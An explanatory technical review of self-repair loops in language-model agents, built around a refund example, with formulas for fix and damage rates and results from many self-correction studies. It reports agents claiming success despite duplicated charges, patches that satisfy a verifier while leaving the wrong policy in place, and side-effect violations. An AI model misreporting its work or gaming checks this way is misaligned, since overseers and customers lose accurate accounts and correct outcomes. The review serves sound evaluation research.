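# Self-repair in language-model agents: does it fix errors or disturb correct behaviour, and how to tell

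## What is a self-repair loop, and what would count as drift?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose and call tools such as a search engine, a database, a code interpreter or an email account. The model reads the result of each call and picks the next one until the agent finishes the task or runs out of budget. Agents fail often enough that developers build recovery procedures around them, called repair loops. The simplest one runs the task again. Others have the model criticise its failed attempt first, or replace the one step that went wrong and continue from there. None of these procedures retrains the model. A second attempt can also go wrong where the first went right. These unwanted changes are usually called "drift", a term that covers at least four different things.

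### A refund that goes wrong

Take a constructed case. A customer asks an online shop for a refund on headphones that cost €120 and arrived 20 days ago. The shop refunds the full price within 30 days. Its old policy, which nobody removed from the document store, paid only half after the first two weeks. The agent does the following:

1. It looks up the order: €120, arrived 20 days ago.
2. It searches the document store for "refund policy" and opens the first hit, the outdated page.
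3. It reasons that 20 days is past the two-week limit, so the customer gets half.
4. It looks up the customer's payment card.
5. It issues a refund of €60.
6. It tells the customer that €60 is on the way and closes the ticket.

This recorded sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and results is the agent's trace. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), a method for repairing single steps, pairs the trace with a verifier, a function that takes the outcome and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. For the refund, the verifier could compare the shop's database with the expected entry, one refund of €120, and would return 0.

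*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a real test of this kind. It gives agents a simulated customer, a policy document and tools that write to a database, then checks whether the final database matches the only correct outcome and whether the replies contain the necessary information. Yao, Shinn and colleagues note that an agent can pass this check even if it breaks the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm. Other verifiers are unit tests, known answers, or a second language model that acts as judge, and all are imperfect.

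In the trace, the agent goes wrong at step 2, no money moves until step 5, and the verdict comes after step 6. Most of the difficulty of repair comes from the gaps between these events.

### Five decisions

Every repair loop has to settle when to start, what to blame, what to change, how much to run again, and when to accept the result. Three common kinds of loop settle them differently on the refund:

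| Decision | Blind retry | Reflection | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to start | After the verifier rejects the €60 refund | After a rejection, or whenever the model doubts its own work | After the verifier rejects the €60 refund |
| What to blame | Nothing in particular | Whatever the model's criticism names, perhaps "I did not check the date of the policy" | Step 2 |
| What to change | Nothing | The prompt, which now includes the criticism | The search at step 2, now for the policy in force today |
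| How much to run again | Steps 1 to 6 | Steps 1 to 6 | The new step 2 and everything after it; step 1 stays |
| When to accept | The database shows €120 | The database shows €120, or the model finds no further fault | The database shows €120 |

Existing systems differ in when they start a repair, what they change, and how they decide whether to accept the result. *RESKILL* (2026) starts a repair only after a complete run has failed, then changes a set of written skills that the agent uses in its next attempt. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the current action and the five most recent cycles of reasoning, action and result during the run, and intervenes when it detects a loop or an unsupported claim. Its method for accepting a repair also differs. It examines the ten cycles after an intervention and judges, without access to the task's score, whether the agent is making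 progress again.

Blame is the least settled of the five. Bonagiri and colleagues hold a step responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements turns failure into success when everything after it is rerun. By that test, step 2 is responsible for the wrong refund, but so are step 3, where the agent could have noticed the date on the page, and step 5, where typing 120 instead of 60 is enough. The patch at step 5 satisfies the verifier but leaves the agent working from an abolished policy. That patch is easy to find when the repair prompt contains the correct answer, as theirs does (with an instruction not to use it directly).

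How much of a run to repeat affects what anyone can conclude from the result, as well as the cost. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a system that feeds recorded results back to the agents up to a chosen point, then runs the models and tools live. If the refund is then correct, the changed step 2 at least started from the same history as before. A full rerun also repeats step 1 and the original search, which may come out differently.

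### Loops that see the right answer, and loops that guess

Suppose the agent handles 100 refund tickets and gets 70 right. An oracle verifier has access to the truth, which here is the correct amount for each ticket. A loop that starts only when the oracle reports a failure tries to repair the 30 wrong tickets and leaves the other 70 alone. Its success rate cannot fall, even if the "criticism" consists of random words. *RESKILL* reports its results in this form, counting tasks solved on the first pass as successes at every repair budget, so its curve cannot fall either.

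Without the oracle, choosing which tickets to rerun is guesswork. If 20 of the 70 good ones are flagged by mistake, each goes through another run, and some may come back with €60. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. On a set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when correct labels were used to decide when to stop. When the model had to decide for itself, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review. Some of the gain with labels required no insight into the mistake, because a model told that its answer is wrong can earn points just by picking another option.

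Detection is still unreliable in late 2026, though how unreliable depends on the set-up. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs along with checks that should raise an alarm when the program stops working, then changed the environment. In four of five domains, the checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed between 52% and 89% of the resulting failures. A general monitor built from records of normal runs caught most failures in three domains, but in those domains it also raised alarms on 52% to 69% of the programs that still worked after the change. A repair loop triggered by such a monitor would spend much of its time on behaviour that was fine. When the instructions told Codex that only a broken check would call it back, its misses fell from 69% to 6% in one domain and from 95% to 0% in another, with alarms on 9% to 12% of working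 programs. Three open models given the same information still missed 84% or more.

Unneeded intervention can make an agent perform worse. Ji and colleagues found that a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) scored 0.170 on a simulated shopping task with no help, but 0.136 when their system intervened without first checking whether help was needed.

One result in *CausalFlow* seems to contradict the rule about oracles. The reflection baseline starts only if the verifier has rejected the first answer, yet its accuracy on medical questions that need web browsing fell from 34.9% to 31.4%. A loop that leaves accepted answers alone cannot lose any of them. Either this loop reworked some accepted answers after all, or the grader, which is a language model and therefore a fallible oracle, gave the same answer a different grade the second time.

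The protection also covers only what the verifier checks. For example, *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) notes that earlier work on crashes found that the scorer of τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, accepts a duplicated refund.

### Why a second try often works anyway

A language model produces each piece of text by a weighted random draw, so two runs of the same task can diverge early. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, but even at zero the runs do not repeat exactly. Luan and colleagues reran 536 recorded failures of multi-agent systems (several cooperating agents) at temperature zero and got the same failure in 67.97% of executions. Most of the rest failed in some other way, since the full-rerun methods repaired at most 6.90% of cases within three tries.

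Blind retries succeed more often on easier tasks. Suppose the search at step 2 returns the current policy in 3 out of 10 runs, and each run is independent. The chance that at least one of three fresh tries pays €120 is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The chance of success in at least one of k tries is called pass@k, and it is the success rate of a blind retry with an oracle. Any cleverer loop with three tries has to beat that rate.

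The 66% assumes that 3 in 10 is the true rate. If it is only what somebody counted in ten trial runs, plugging it into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The standard remedy is to run the task n times, count c successes, and compute the chance that k runs picked from those n include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

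where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 3 this is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states explicitly. Reflection violates this assumption by design, because the agent sees a criticism of its first try before making the second. We can still measure how many tasks an agent solves within three tries using reflection, but we have to count them directly and compare the result with three tries made without criticism.

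Pass@k also can't be calculated from an average success rate, because tasks differ in difficulty. Yao and colleagues also defined the opposite measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k tries succeed. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved about 61% of their retail tasks in a single try and about 25% in all eight of eight tries. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, all eight tries would have succeeded only about 2% of the time. So some tasks succeeded almost always and others almost never. Tasks that fail on the first try are disproportionately the hard ones, so another blind try helps less than the average suggests. Pass^k is arguably the measure that matters for a shop, because the customer gets one refund and nobody is there to pick the best of three attempts.

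### Four things called drift

The clearest kind of drift is a correct result becoming wrong. For example, an agent correctly pays €120 on a ticket, then an unnecessary repair changes the amount to €60. *MASIF* (2026), a study of hidden faults in multi-agent systems, separately reports the share of successful runs that stay successful after a step is replaced and the share of failed runs that the replacement rescues. It reports each alongside the result of a replay that keeps the original step.

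In a second sense, "drift" means that the edit is larger than the fault. In the refund trace, the fault is one search query. A repair can add the word "current" to the query or discard the agent's whole plan, and both may end with €120 in the customer's account. Bonagiri and colleagues describe their repairs as having "minimal behavioral drift", but they measure how much the text of the new step overlaps with the text of the old one. Changing one word in a query can greatly change what the agent does in steps 3 to 6, and their score doesn't measure that later behaviour.

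After a repair, an agent may reach the same result by a different route. It might ask the customer for a photograph of the headphones, look up past complaints, and then pay the €120. Whether that is drift depends on the definition. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines drift against a set of valid traces, because most tasks have more than one good solution. Drift begins at the step from which the run no longer matches any of them, and swapping the order of two lookups does not count. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) runs a task repeatedly and scores how similar the runs are, once for the result and again for the route (which actions, in what order). Swapping the two lookups lowers the route score. The first definition is closer to what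 a shop cares about, but somebody has to write down the valid traces. The second needs no such set and is easy to compute. It also shows that routes vary without any repair, so a changed route is weak evidence that the repair changed it unless one knows how much routes vary anyway.

A detour can be harmful. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on email, calendar and ticket tasks and found violations, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting an unintended recipient, in 15.2% of runs. Violation rates differed by a factor of 4.7 among models that reached their goals about equally often.

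The last kind is a repair that has lasting effects on the world or on later tasks. Each retry in a test environment starts from a fresh database, but in a live shop the first €60 has already left the account. A blind retry that gets everything right then pays €120 on top of that. El Hamraoui and colleagues treat drift that includes a write as a separate type because resetting the message history does not undo the payment.

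Trofimov and Novikov examined recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had already taken effect, and estimate that 24.6% of the recoveries left a violation behind, mostly duplicated actions. Their sample is weighted heavily towards older and smaller models. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on requests that time out. When the original request was still in transit and would go through later, frontier models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. Agents reported success in 90% of all episodes with a duplicate. Li counts the duplicate even if the agent reverses it afterwards, since "a refunded double charge was still charged". In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), checking whether an action had already happened before retrying it cut the share of runs with duplicates from 76% to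 20% at the highest fault level.

A loop that stores what it learned can also hurt performance on later tasks. When Ji and colleagues removed the lessons about past failures from an agent's permanent notes, its score on new shopping tasks rose from 0.335 to 0.391. An agent that keeps "always double-check the policy date" in its notes for every ticket may do worse on tickets where the date was never a problem.

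A loop can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. A full retry in a test environment changes everything about the run but harms nothing outside it. The patch at step 5 changes only one number, but in the live shop it makes a second payment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested a small edit. They froze agents that had entered a wrong value, rewrote that one call in the trace to show the right value, and left the world unchanged. Models that continued from there got 44% of the remaining items right, against 50% with the error left visible. Adding a truthful note about the mistake next to the untouched call raised the figure to 66%, against 51% for an empty note of the same length. In the refund case, the same kind of edit would change €60 to €120 in the trace but not in the bank, so the agent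 would close the ticket with the customer still €60 short.

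## How do fixes and new errors add up?

A repair loop without an oracle reworks some right answers along with the wrong ones, so its effect on accuracy depends on two rates. The fix rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that the loop makes right. The damage rate, b, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 refund tickets right, and a repair loop then reviews all 100. With a fix rate of 30% and a damage rate of 10%, the loop fixes 6 of the 20 wrong tickets and breaks 8 of the 80 right ones, leaving 78 right. The total falls even though the loop is three times as likely to fix a wrong ticket as to break a right one, because it started with four times as many right tickets as wrong ones.

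Write p for the accuracy before the loop. Accuracy after one round is then

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

where p(1 − b) is the share of tickets that were right and stay right, and (1 − p)a is the share that the loop fixes. Subtracting p gives the change, (1 − p)a − pb. The loop helps only if (1 − p)a is larger than pb, which is the same as

a / b > p / (1 − p)

This is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of tasks with results recorded before and after the loop. It becomes a prediction only when someone applies the rates to new tasks or further rounds.

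The right-hand side grows quickly with accuracy. It is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%, as Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*. At 95%, even a loop that fixes every error lowers accuracy if it breaks more than one in 19 correct answers.

### The same loop helps a weak agent and hurts a strong one

If the two rates stay the same from round to round, the formula can be applied to its own output. For a = 30% and b = 10%, three agents of different strength fare as follows:

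| Accuracy at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 66% | 69.6% | 75% |
| 80% | 78% | 76.8% | 76.1% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% | 82.2% | 79.3% | 75% |

Accuracy stops changing when the loop breaks as many tickets as it fixes, that is, when (1 − p)a equals pb. Solving for p gives a/(a + b), here 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. This is both the long-run accuracy and the break-even point, so the loop improves agents that start below it and worsens those that start above it.

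Real models show the same pattern. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 11 models, all old by now, the same question a second time with their first answer in view. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.0%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo broke a smaller share of its right answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo (3.2% against 4.4%) and corrected a smaller share of its wrong ones (23.9% against 33.8%). Starting accuracy determined which model improved and which got worse. If the two models had swapped rates, GPT-4 Turbo would still have fallen, to 91.6%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo would still have risen, to 83.2%.

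Rewording the prompt mostly raises or lowers both rates together. In the 2024 study, telling Llama3-8B to look for mistakes raised its fix rate from 29.3% to 48.7% on average over three datasets, but also raised its damage rate from 9.1% to 32.2%. By the formula, this lowers the break-even accuracy from about 76% to about 60%. A prompt that stressed confidence cut the damage rate to 3.8% but also halved the fix rate.

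### Adding a trigger

A loop doesn't have to review everything. Let s be the share of wrong results on which some trigger fires, and f the share of right results on which it fires by mistake. The change in accuracy becomes

(1 − p)sa − pfb

If the loop that lost two tickets is given a trigger with s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, it reviews 16 of the 20 wrong tickets and fixes 4.8 of them on average. It also reviews 8 of the 80 right tickets and breaks 0.8 on average. The loop now gains four tickets overall, although the agent is no better at repair.

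The trigger in this example could be much worse and the loop would still fix more tickets than it breaks, because the two are equal only when s falls to 1.33 times f. But if f rises to 0.6, the loop fixes 4.8 tickets and breaks 4.8. The general monitor that Cao, Deng and Kersting tested had a false alarm rate of about 0.6 in three domains.

In this formula, a and b must be the rates among the results that the trigger picks out, as *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) defines them. These can differ from the rates over all results. A trigger based on the model's own confidence will tend to pick right answers in which the model had low confidence, and the model may change those easily. If the loop broke half of the 8 right tickets under review instead of a tenth, the gain would fall from 4 points to 0.8.

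In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer right or wrong, and then answered again. It confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so f was 0.02 and s was 0.32. Accuracy still rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, because the trigger so rarely disturbed a right answer.

The model also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just confirmed, so its verdict did not fully determine whether it changed an answer. When it did change one, it succeeded roughly 28% to 40% of the time, whether or not it had flagged the answer as wrong. Noticing an error and knowing the right answer seem to be fairly separate abilities, at least for trivia.

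### From one question to a whole dataset

The calculations so far treat all tickets alike. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, start from a single question instead. Each question has a confidence probability, the chance that a right answer stays right through one review, and a critique probability, the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. In the letters used above, these are 1 − b and a for that one question. If P₀ is the chance that the first answer is right, the chance after t rounds is

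Pₜ = U − αᵗ(U − P₀), with U = a/(a + b) and α = 1 − a − b

The chance of a correct answer settles at U, and α is the fraction of the distance to U that remains after each round. With a = 0.30, b = 0.10 and P₀ = 0.80, three rounds give 0.75 + 0.6³ × 0.05, or 76.1%, as in the table. If b is zero, as with an oracle verifier, U is 1 and the answer is eventually right.

Yang and colleagues go from single questions to a dataset by averaging the two probabilities and assuming that the averages don't change between rounds. They can then measure both averages in one round and predict the accuracy in all later rounds. They compared these predictions with five actual rounds, using eight models, from GPT-4 Turbo down to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and eight datasets that included maths, code and general knowledge. They ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset, and checked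 the fit by plotting the predicted and actual curves together, which lie close to each other. When they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B to different values between 0% and 100%, the final accuracy was the same each time.

The theory also covers loops that lower accuracy. Adding "Are you sure?" to the prompt made Llama3-8B give up right answers on GSM8K. This pushed U below the starting accuracy, and accuracy then fell towards U with each round. The 2025 paper concludes that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning review without outside evidence. That conclusion is too strong, because U depends on the two rates, and the rates come from models of 2023 and 2024.

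### Why accuracy alone hides both rates

Most evaluations give accuracy before and after a loop. The difference between them can't determine both the rate at which the loop fixes wrong answers and the rate at which it breaks right ones. Reitich illustrates this with a result from Huang, Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. The review may have fixed none of the nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken 17, so the fix rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the version with an oracle, where GPT-4 revised only wrong answers, it reached 195, so it must have fixed four and broken none.

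The remedy is a paired audit, which records for every task whether the result was right before the step and whether it was right after, by the same rule. Reitich ran one on 500 generated arithmetic problems. A model first solved each problem alone, then again with another model's worked solution in view. This is help from outside and not self-repair, but the accounting is the same. A further audit covered 1,319 GSM8K problems, where Llama 3.2 wrote two candidate answers and Qwen 2.5 chose between them. The table sets these results beside the two GPT models from the 2024 study, with the break-even accuracy a/(a + b) worked out for each row:

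| Step | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fix rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo answers again | 81.3% | 84.0% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo answers again | 93.6% | 92.1% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 sees Mistral's solution | 83.8% | 67.4% | 39.5% | 27.2% | 59% |
| Mistral sees Llama 3.2's solution | 34.6% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 5.8% | 93% |
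| Qwen 2.5 picks one of two answers by Llama 3.2 | 71.8% | 74.0% | 11.9% | 1.6% | 88% |

Llama 3.2 lost 16 points even though its fix rate was higher than either GPT model's, so a fix rate alone can't show whether a loop is worth running. It also can't show that the agent repaired anything. Suppose every ticket has an 80% chance of success on every run, and the agent simply runs all 100 again. On average, 16 of the 20 tickets that were wrong the first time come out right, and 16 of the 80 that were right come out wrong. Chance alone produces a fix rate of 80% and a damage rate of 20%, so an audit needs a control run for comparison.

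Faulty grading can distort both rates too. If the model runs out of space before stating its first answer, the grader marks it wrong, and a second attempt that fits looks like a fix. Chen and colleagues separated such cases from those where the grader could read both answers. Across 12 combinations of model and task with a meaningful share of unreadable answers, changes in readability moved accuracy more than changes in the answers themselves. When they switched to a prompt that left fewer second answers cut off, an apparent loss became an apparent gain. Most of their models had 12 billion parameters or fewer. In a limited check on two much larger ones, apparent effects reached 27.5 points, and none of that came from questions with two readable answers.

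### What newer models show

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), independently derive the same break-even rule. They call the fix rate the error correction rate and the damage rate the error introduction rate. They tested seven models on GSM8K, MATH (harder maths problems) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning). Three models did not lose accuracy when they reviewed their answers repeatedly: o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 was among those that lost accuracy. As of late 2026, all of these models have successors.

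In their data, a damage rate of about 0.5% separates the models that lose accuracy from those that don't. The threshold is this low because the models are already good. By the formula, at an accuracy of 95% and a fix rate of 10%, the loop breaks even at a damage rate of 0.53%. At an accuracy of 80% and the same fix rate, it breaks even at 2.5%. The 0.5% threshold is therefore specific to these models and tasks, and a team whose agent fails one ticket in five shouldn't adopt it as a rule.

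Liu and Meng also tried lowering the damage rate. A prompt that made GPT-4o-mini verify its answer before revising it cut the rate from 2% to 0% and turned a 6.2-point loss in accuracy into a 0.2-point gain. A damage rate of 2% can lower accuracy by at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. As the tiny gain illustrates, stopping the damage prevents losses, but accuracy rises only if the model can also correct errors.

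### Do the rates carry over to new tasks?

Reitich tested this with three separately generated sets of arithmetic problems, using the rates from two sets to predict accuracy on the third. For Mistral with Llama 3.2's solutions in view, the predictions of overall accuracy were off by 0.8 points on average, but the third set had the same mix of difficulty as the other two. When Reitich changed the mix so that all problems had the same depth (the number of nested operations), the average error grew to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth cut it to 3.8 points.

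The overall rates looked accurate because they were too high for some depths and too low for others, and these errors cancelled out. A shop that measures its loop on ordinary refunds could make the same mistake about a week full of disputed ones. Separate rates for each kind of ticket would help, if the shop knows which kinds matter. On GSM8K, Reitich found that six visible features of the problem text, such as its length, only weakly separated high rates from low ones.

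The rates also depend on what the repair prompt contains. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also included material written by Mistral. A damage rate therefore applies to a particular repair step with particular inputs, and needs to be measured again when new context is added to the prompt.

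### Why the remaining failures get harder

Long-run accuracy depends on the rates staying constant over many rounds, but the fix rate may fall as easy errors are fixed and hard ones remain. Suppose that of the 20 wrong tickets, 10 are easy, with a 50% chance of being fixed per round, and 10 are hard, with a 10% chance. An oracle protects the right tickets. The overall fix rate in the first round is 30%, as before. On average, 5 easy and 9 hard tickets then remain, so the fix rate falls to 24% in the second round and 19% in the third. After ten rounds, 3 or 4 tickets would still be wrong on average, nearly all of them hard, whereas a constant rate of 30% would leave fewer than one.

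In this example, the agent does not change and each ticket's chance stays constant. This is the weak point in going from single questions to a dataset. Yang and colleagues checked that the average rates hold steady over several rounds, but they show this only for Llama3-8B.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) found that a weaker model corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a stronger one corrected only 16.7%. Li hypothesizes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. If so, a better agent has more correct answers that self-repair could spoil, and it fixes a smaller share of its errors.

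Triggers can also get worse over the rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) examines loops in which the model itself decides whether an answer needs more work. The models got worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop, so f rose. Sorting is a likely cause here as well, because right answers that the model recognises leave the loop, while those it doubts stay in.

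### What a loop remembers

The formulas also assume that only the current result matters, not how the agent reached it. Yang and colleagues made this partly true by giving each round of their loop only the question and the latest answer. The formulas in *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), another version of Liu and Meng's paper, describe their loop as working the same way. An agent that keeps its earlier criticisms in view, or writes lessons into its notes, breaks the assumption. Its fix rate may rise as it rules out causes, or fall as it settles on a wrong one.

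Even without such memory, some "wrong" results are harder to fix than others. A refund of €12 caused by a missing zero is easy to spot on review, so it will probably be corrected in the first round. A refund of €60 that follows the outdated policy looks correct to anyone who reads that policy, so the error may remain after many rounds.

Reitich tested how much this matters by chaining two steps. Mistral solved each problem with Llama 3.2's solution in view, and Qwen 2.5 then checked the answer and replaced it if it looked wrong. If only the current result mattered, multiplying the two steps' rates would give the rates for the whole chain. The multiplied rates were close on average, but in some groups of tasks a rate was off by up to 13 percentage points. Predictions for new problems were off by up to 12 points when they used one set of rates for every group, and by up to 6 when each group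 had its own.

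## Does a model improve its work by reviewing it without outside evidence?

A model that reviews its own answer without outside evidence, such as a test result or a newly opened document, has only the question and what it has already written. Two methods from 2023 made self-review popular, though much of one method's success depended on outside evidence.

### How Self-Refine and Reflexion work

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model as writer, critic and editor:

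1. The model writes a first answer.
2. A second prompt shows the model the task and its answer and asks for feedback. Examples in the prompt demonstrate feedback that points to a specific passage and proposes a concrete change.
3. If the feedback says that the answer is good enough, or if the loop has run four times, it stops and returns the latest answer.
4. Otherwise, a third prompt asks for a new version, with all earlier answers and feedback in view, and the loop goes back to step 2.

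Self-Refine tested whether GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could improve their work on seven tasks by reviewing and revising it. The largest gains came on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. In dialogue, judges preferred GPT-4's refined reply 74.6% of the time and its first reply 25.4% of the time. The paper lists this as a gain of 49.2 points, but that figure is the gap between wins and losses in a single comparison, so it isn't equivalent to a rise in accuracy. On school maths, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The maths gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source could tell the model that its answer was wrong.

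*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop designed for agents that act over many steps. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the trace. After a failure, a third model reads the trace and the score and writes a short note about what went wrong. The note goes into a memory that usually holds one to three notes, the environment resets, and the actor tries again with the notes in its context. In one simulated household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug and then tried the wrong desk. It wrote in its note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its second attempt succeeded.

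With these notes, the agent solved 130 of 134 household tasks within 12 trials, about 22 percentage points more than when it retried without them. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, rose from 80% to 91%. On a second set of Python problems, its score fell from 80% to 77% because the agent's own tests too often passed faulty programs.

The evaluator differed by task. For questions about Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the correct one, so the loop had an oracle. Plain retries with the same oracle solved none of the questions the agent had failed at first, so extra tries alone don't explain the gain there. For code, the agent wrote tests and ran them. Running a program provides outside evidence even when the model wrote the tests.

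Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the coding loop one at a time, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding tests without reflection left the rate at 60%, adding both raised it to 68%, and adding reflection without tests lowered it to 52%. That drop was only four problems, but their explanation is plausible: without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already right, so it kept editing.

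### The objection: correct answers decided when to stop

Huang and colleagues tested what happens when that help disappears. They used the Reflexion prompts for HotpotQA, the set of Wikipedia questions, and prompts from a similar method for GSM8K and CommonSenseQA (the multiple-choice questions mentioned earlier). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the correct answers and without them:

| Model and task | First answer | Correct answer decides when to stop | Model decides, round 1 | Model decides, round 2 |
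|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

In every row, the score rises only when the correct answers are available. The models date from 2023 and the HotpotQA rows cover only 100 questions, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but they changed how researchers interpreted earlier results that relied on an oracle.

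Huang and colleagues suggest that the losses come from the request to review. If a model has already given its best answer, asking it to look for problems adds no information about the question but can push it towards a different answer. Multiple-choice questions make this worse because their wrong options look plausible.

Huang and colleagues also found a problem with one of Self-Refine's largest gains. On a task that required writing a sentence containing up to 30 given words, ChatGPT's score had risen from 44% to 67%, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any review, and the Self-Refine loop then lowered the score to 75.1%. The original gain is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can review its work.

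### Finding an error and correcting it

A review can fail because the model doesn't notice the error or because it can't produce anything better. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting errors separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap, and labelled the first wrong step, if any, in each. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best model, correctly located the first mistake or said there was none in 52.9% of cases.

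To test correction, they gave the true location to PaLM 2, the model that had written the solutions. It went back to the wrong step, generated a different version of it, and continued from there. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step:

| Task | Fix rate, true location | Fix rate, random location | Damage rate, true location | Damage rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
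| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the error's location clearly helped, but the title's claim that models "can correct them" overstates the result. The model fixed fewer than half of the wrong answers on every task, and restarting from a random step fixed 29% to 59% as many. The damage rates are based on very few solutions (45 on most tasks, so 6.7% is three solutions). Tyen and colleagues calculate that an agent that tracked objects with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%, even if it were given perfect error locations.

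Fixing an error can be harder than finding it. Madaan and colleagues examined failed Self-Refine runs on maths and code, and attributed 33% of the failures to feedback that pointed to the wrong place and 61% to feedback that proposed the wrong fix. A puzzle step is often simple enough for the model to get right on a second try, but making a slow program faster requires an idea that the model may not have.

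### Do models notice errors planted in their own reasoning?

A model can also correct itself in the middle of an answer, without a separate review step. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Each of seven models wrote the beginning of a solution to a maths problem. Another model then planted an error in it, for instance by changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continued as if it had written the error itself. The prompt didn't mention a mistake.

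On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), fell from 96.4% to 89.3%, while Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%. The three smallest models dropped to between 9% and 12%. QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, scored 66.4% when the error was in its own text, but 24.0% when another model had written the beginning. Silver and colleagues suspect that its self-checking depends on a familiar writing style.

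Planted errors are probably easier for a model to catch than its own. In one example, the question gives an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay and the altered solution uses 1.5, so the model only has to check the solution against the question. A model's own errors often come from a misunderstanding that is still there when it reviews its work.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested both kinds. The experiment placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the share of the model's success with the user's errors that disappears when the error is its own:

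blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

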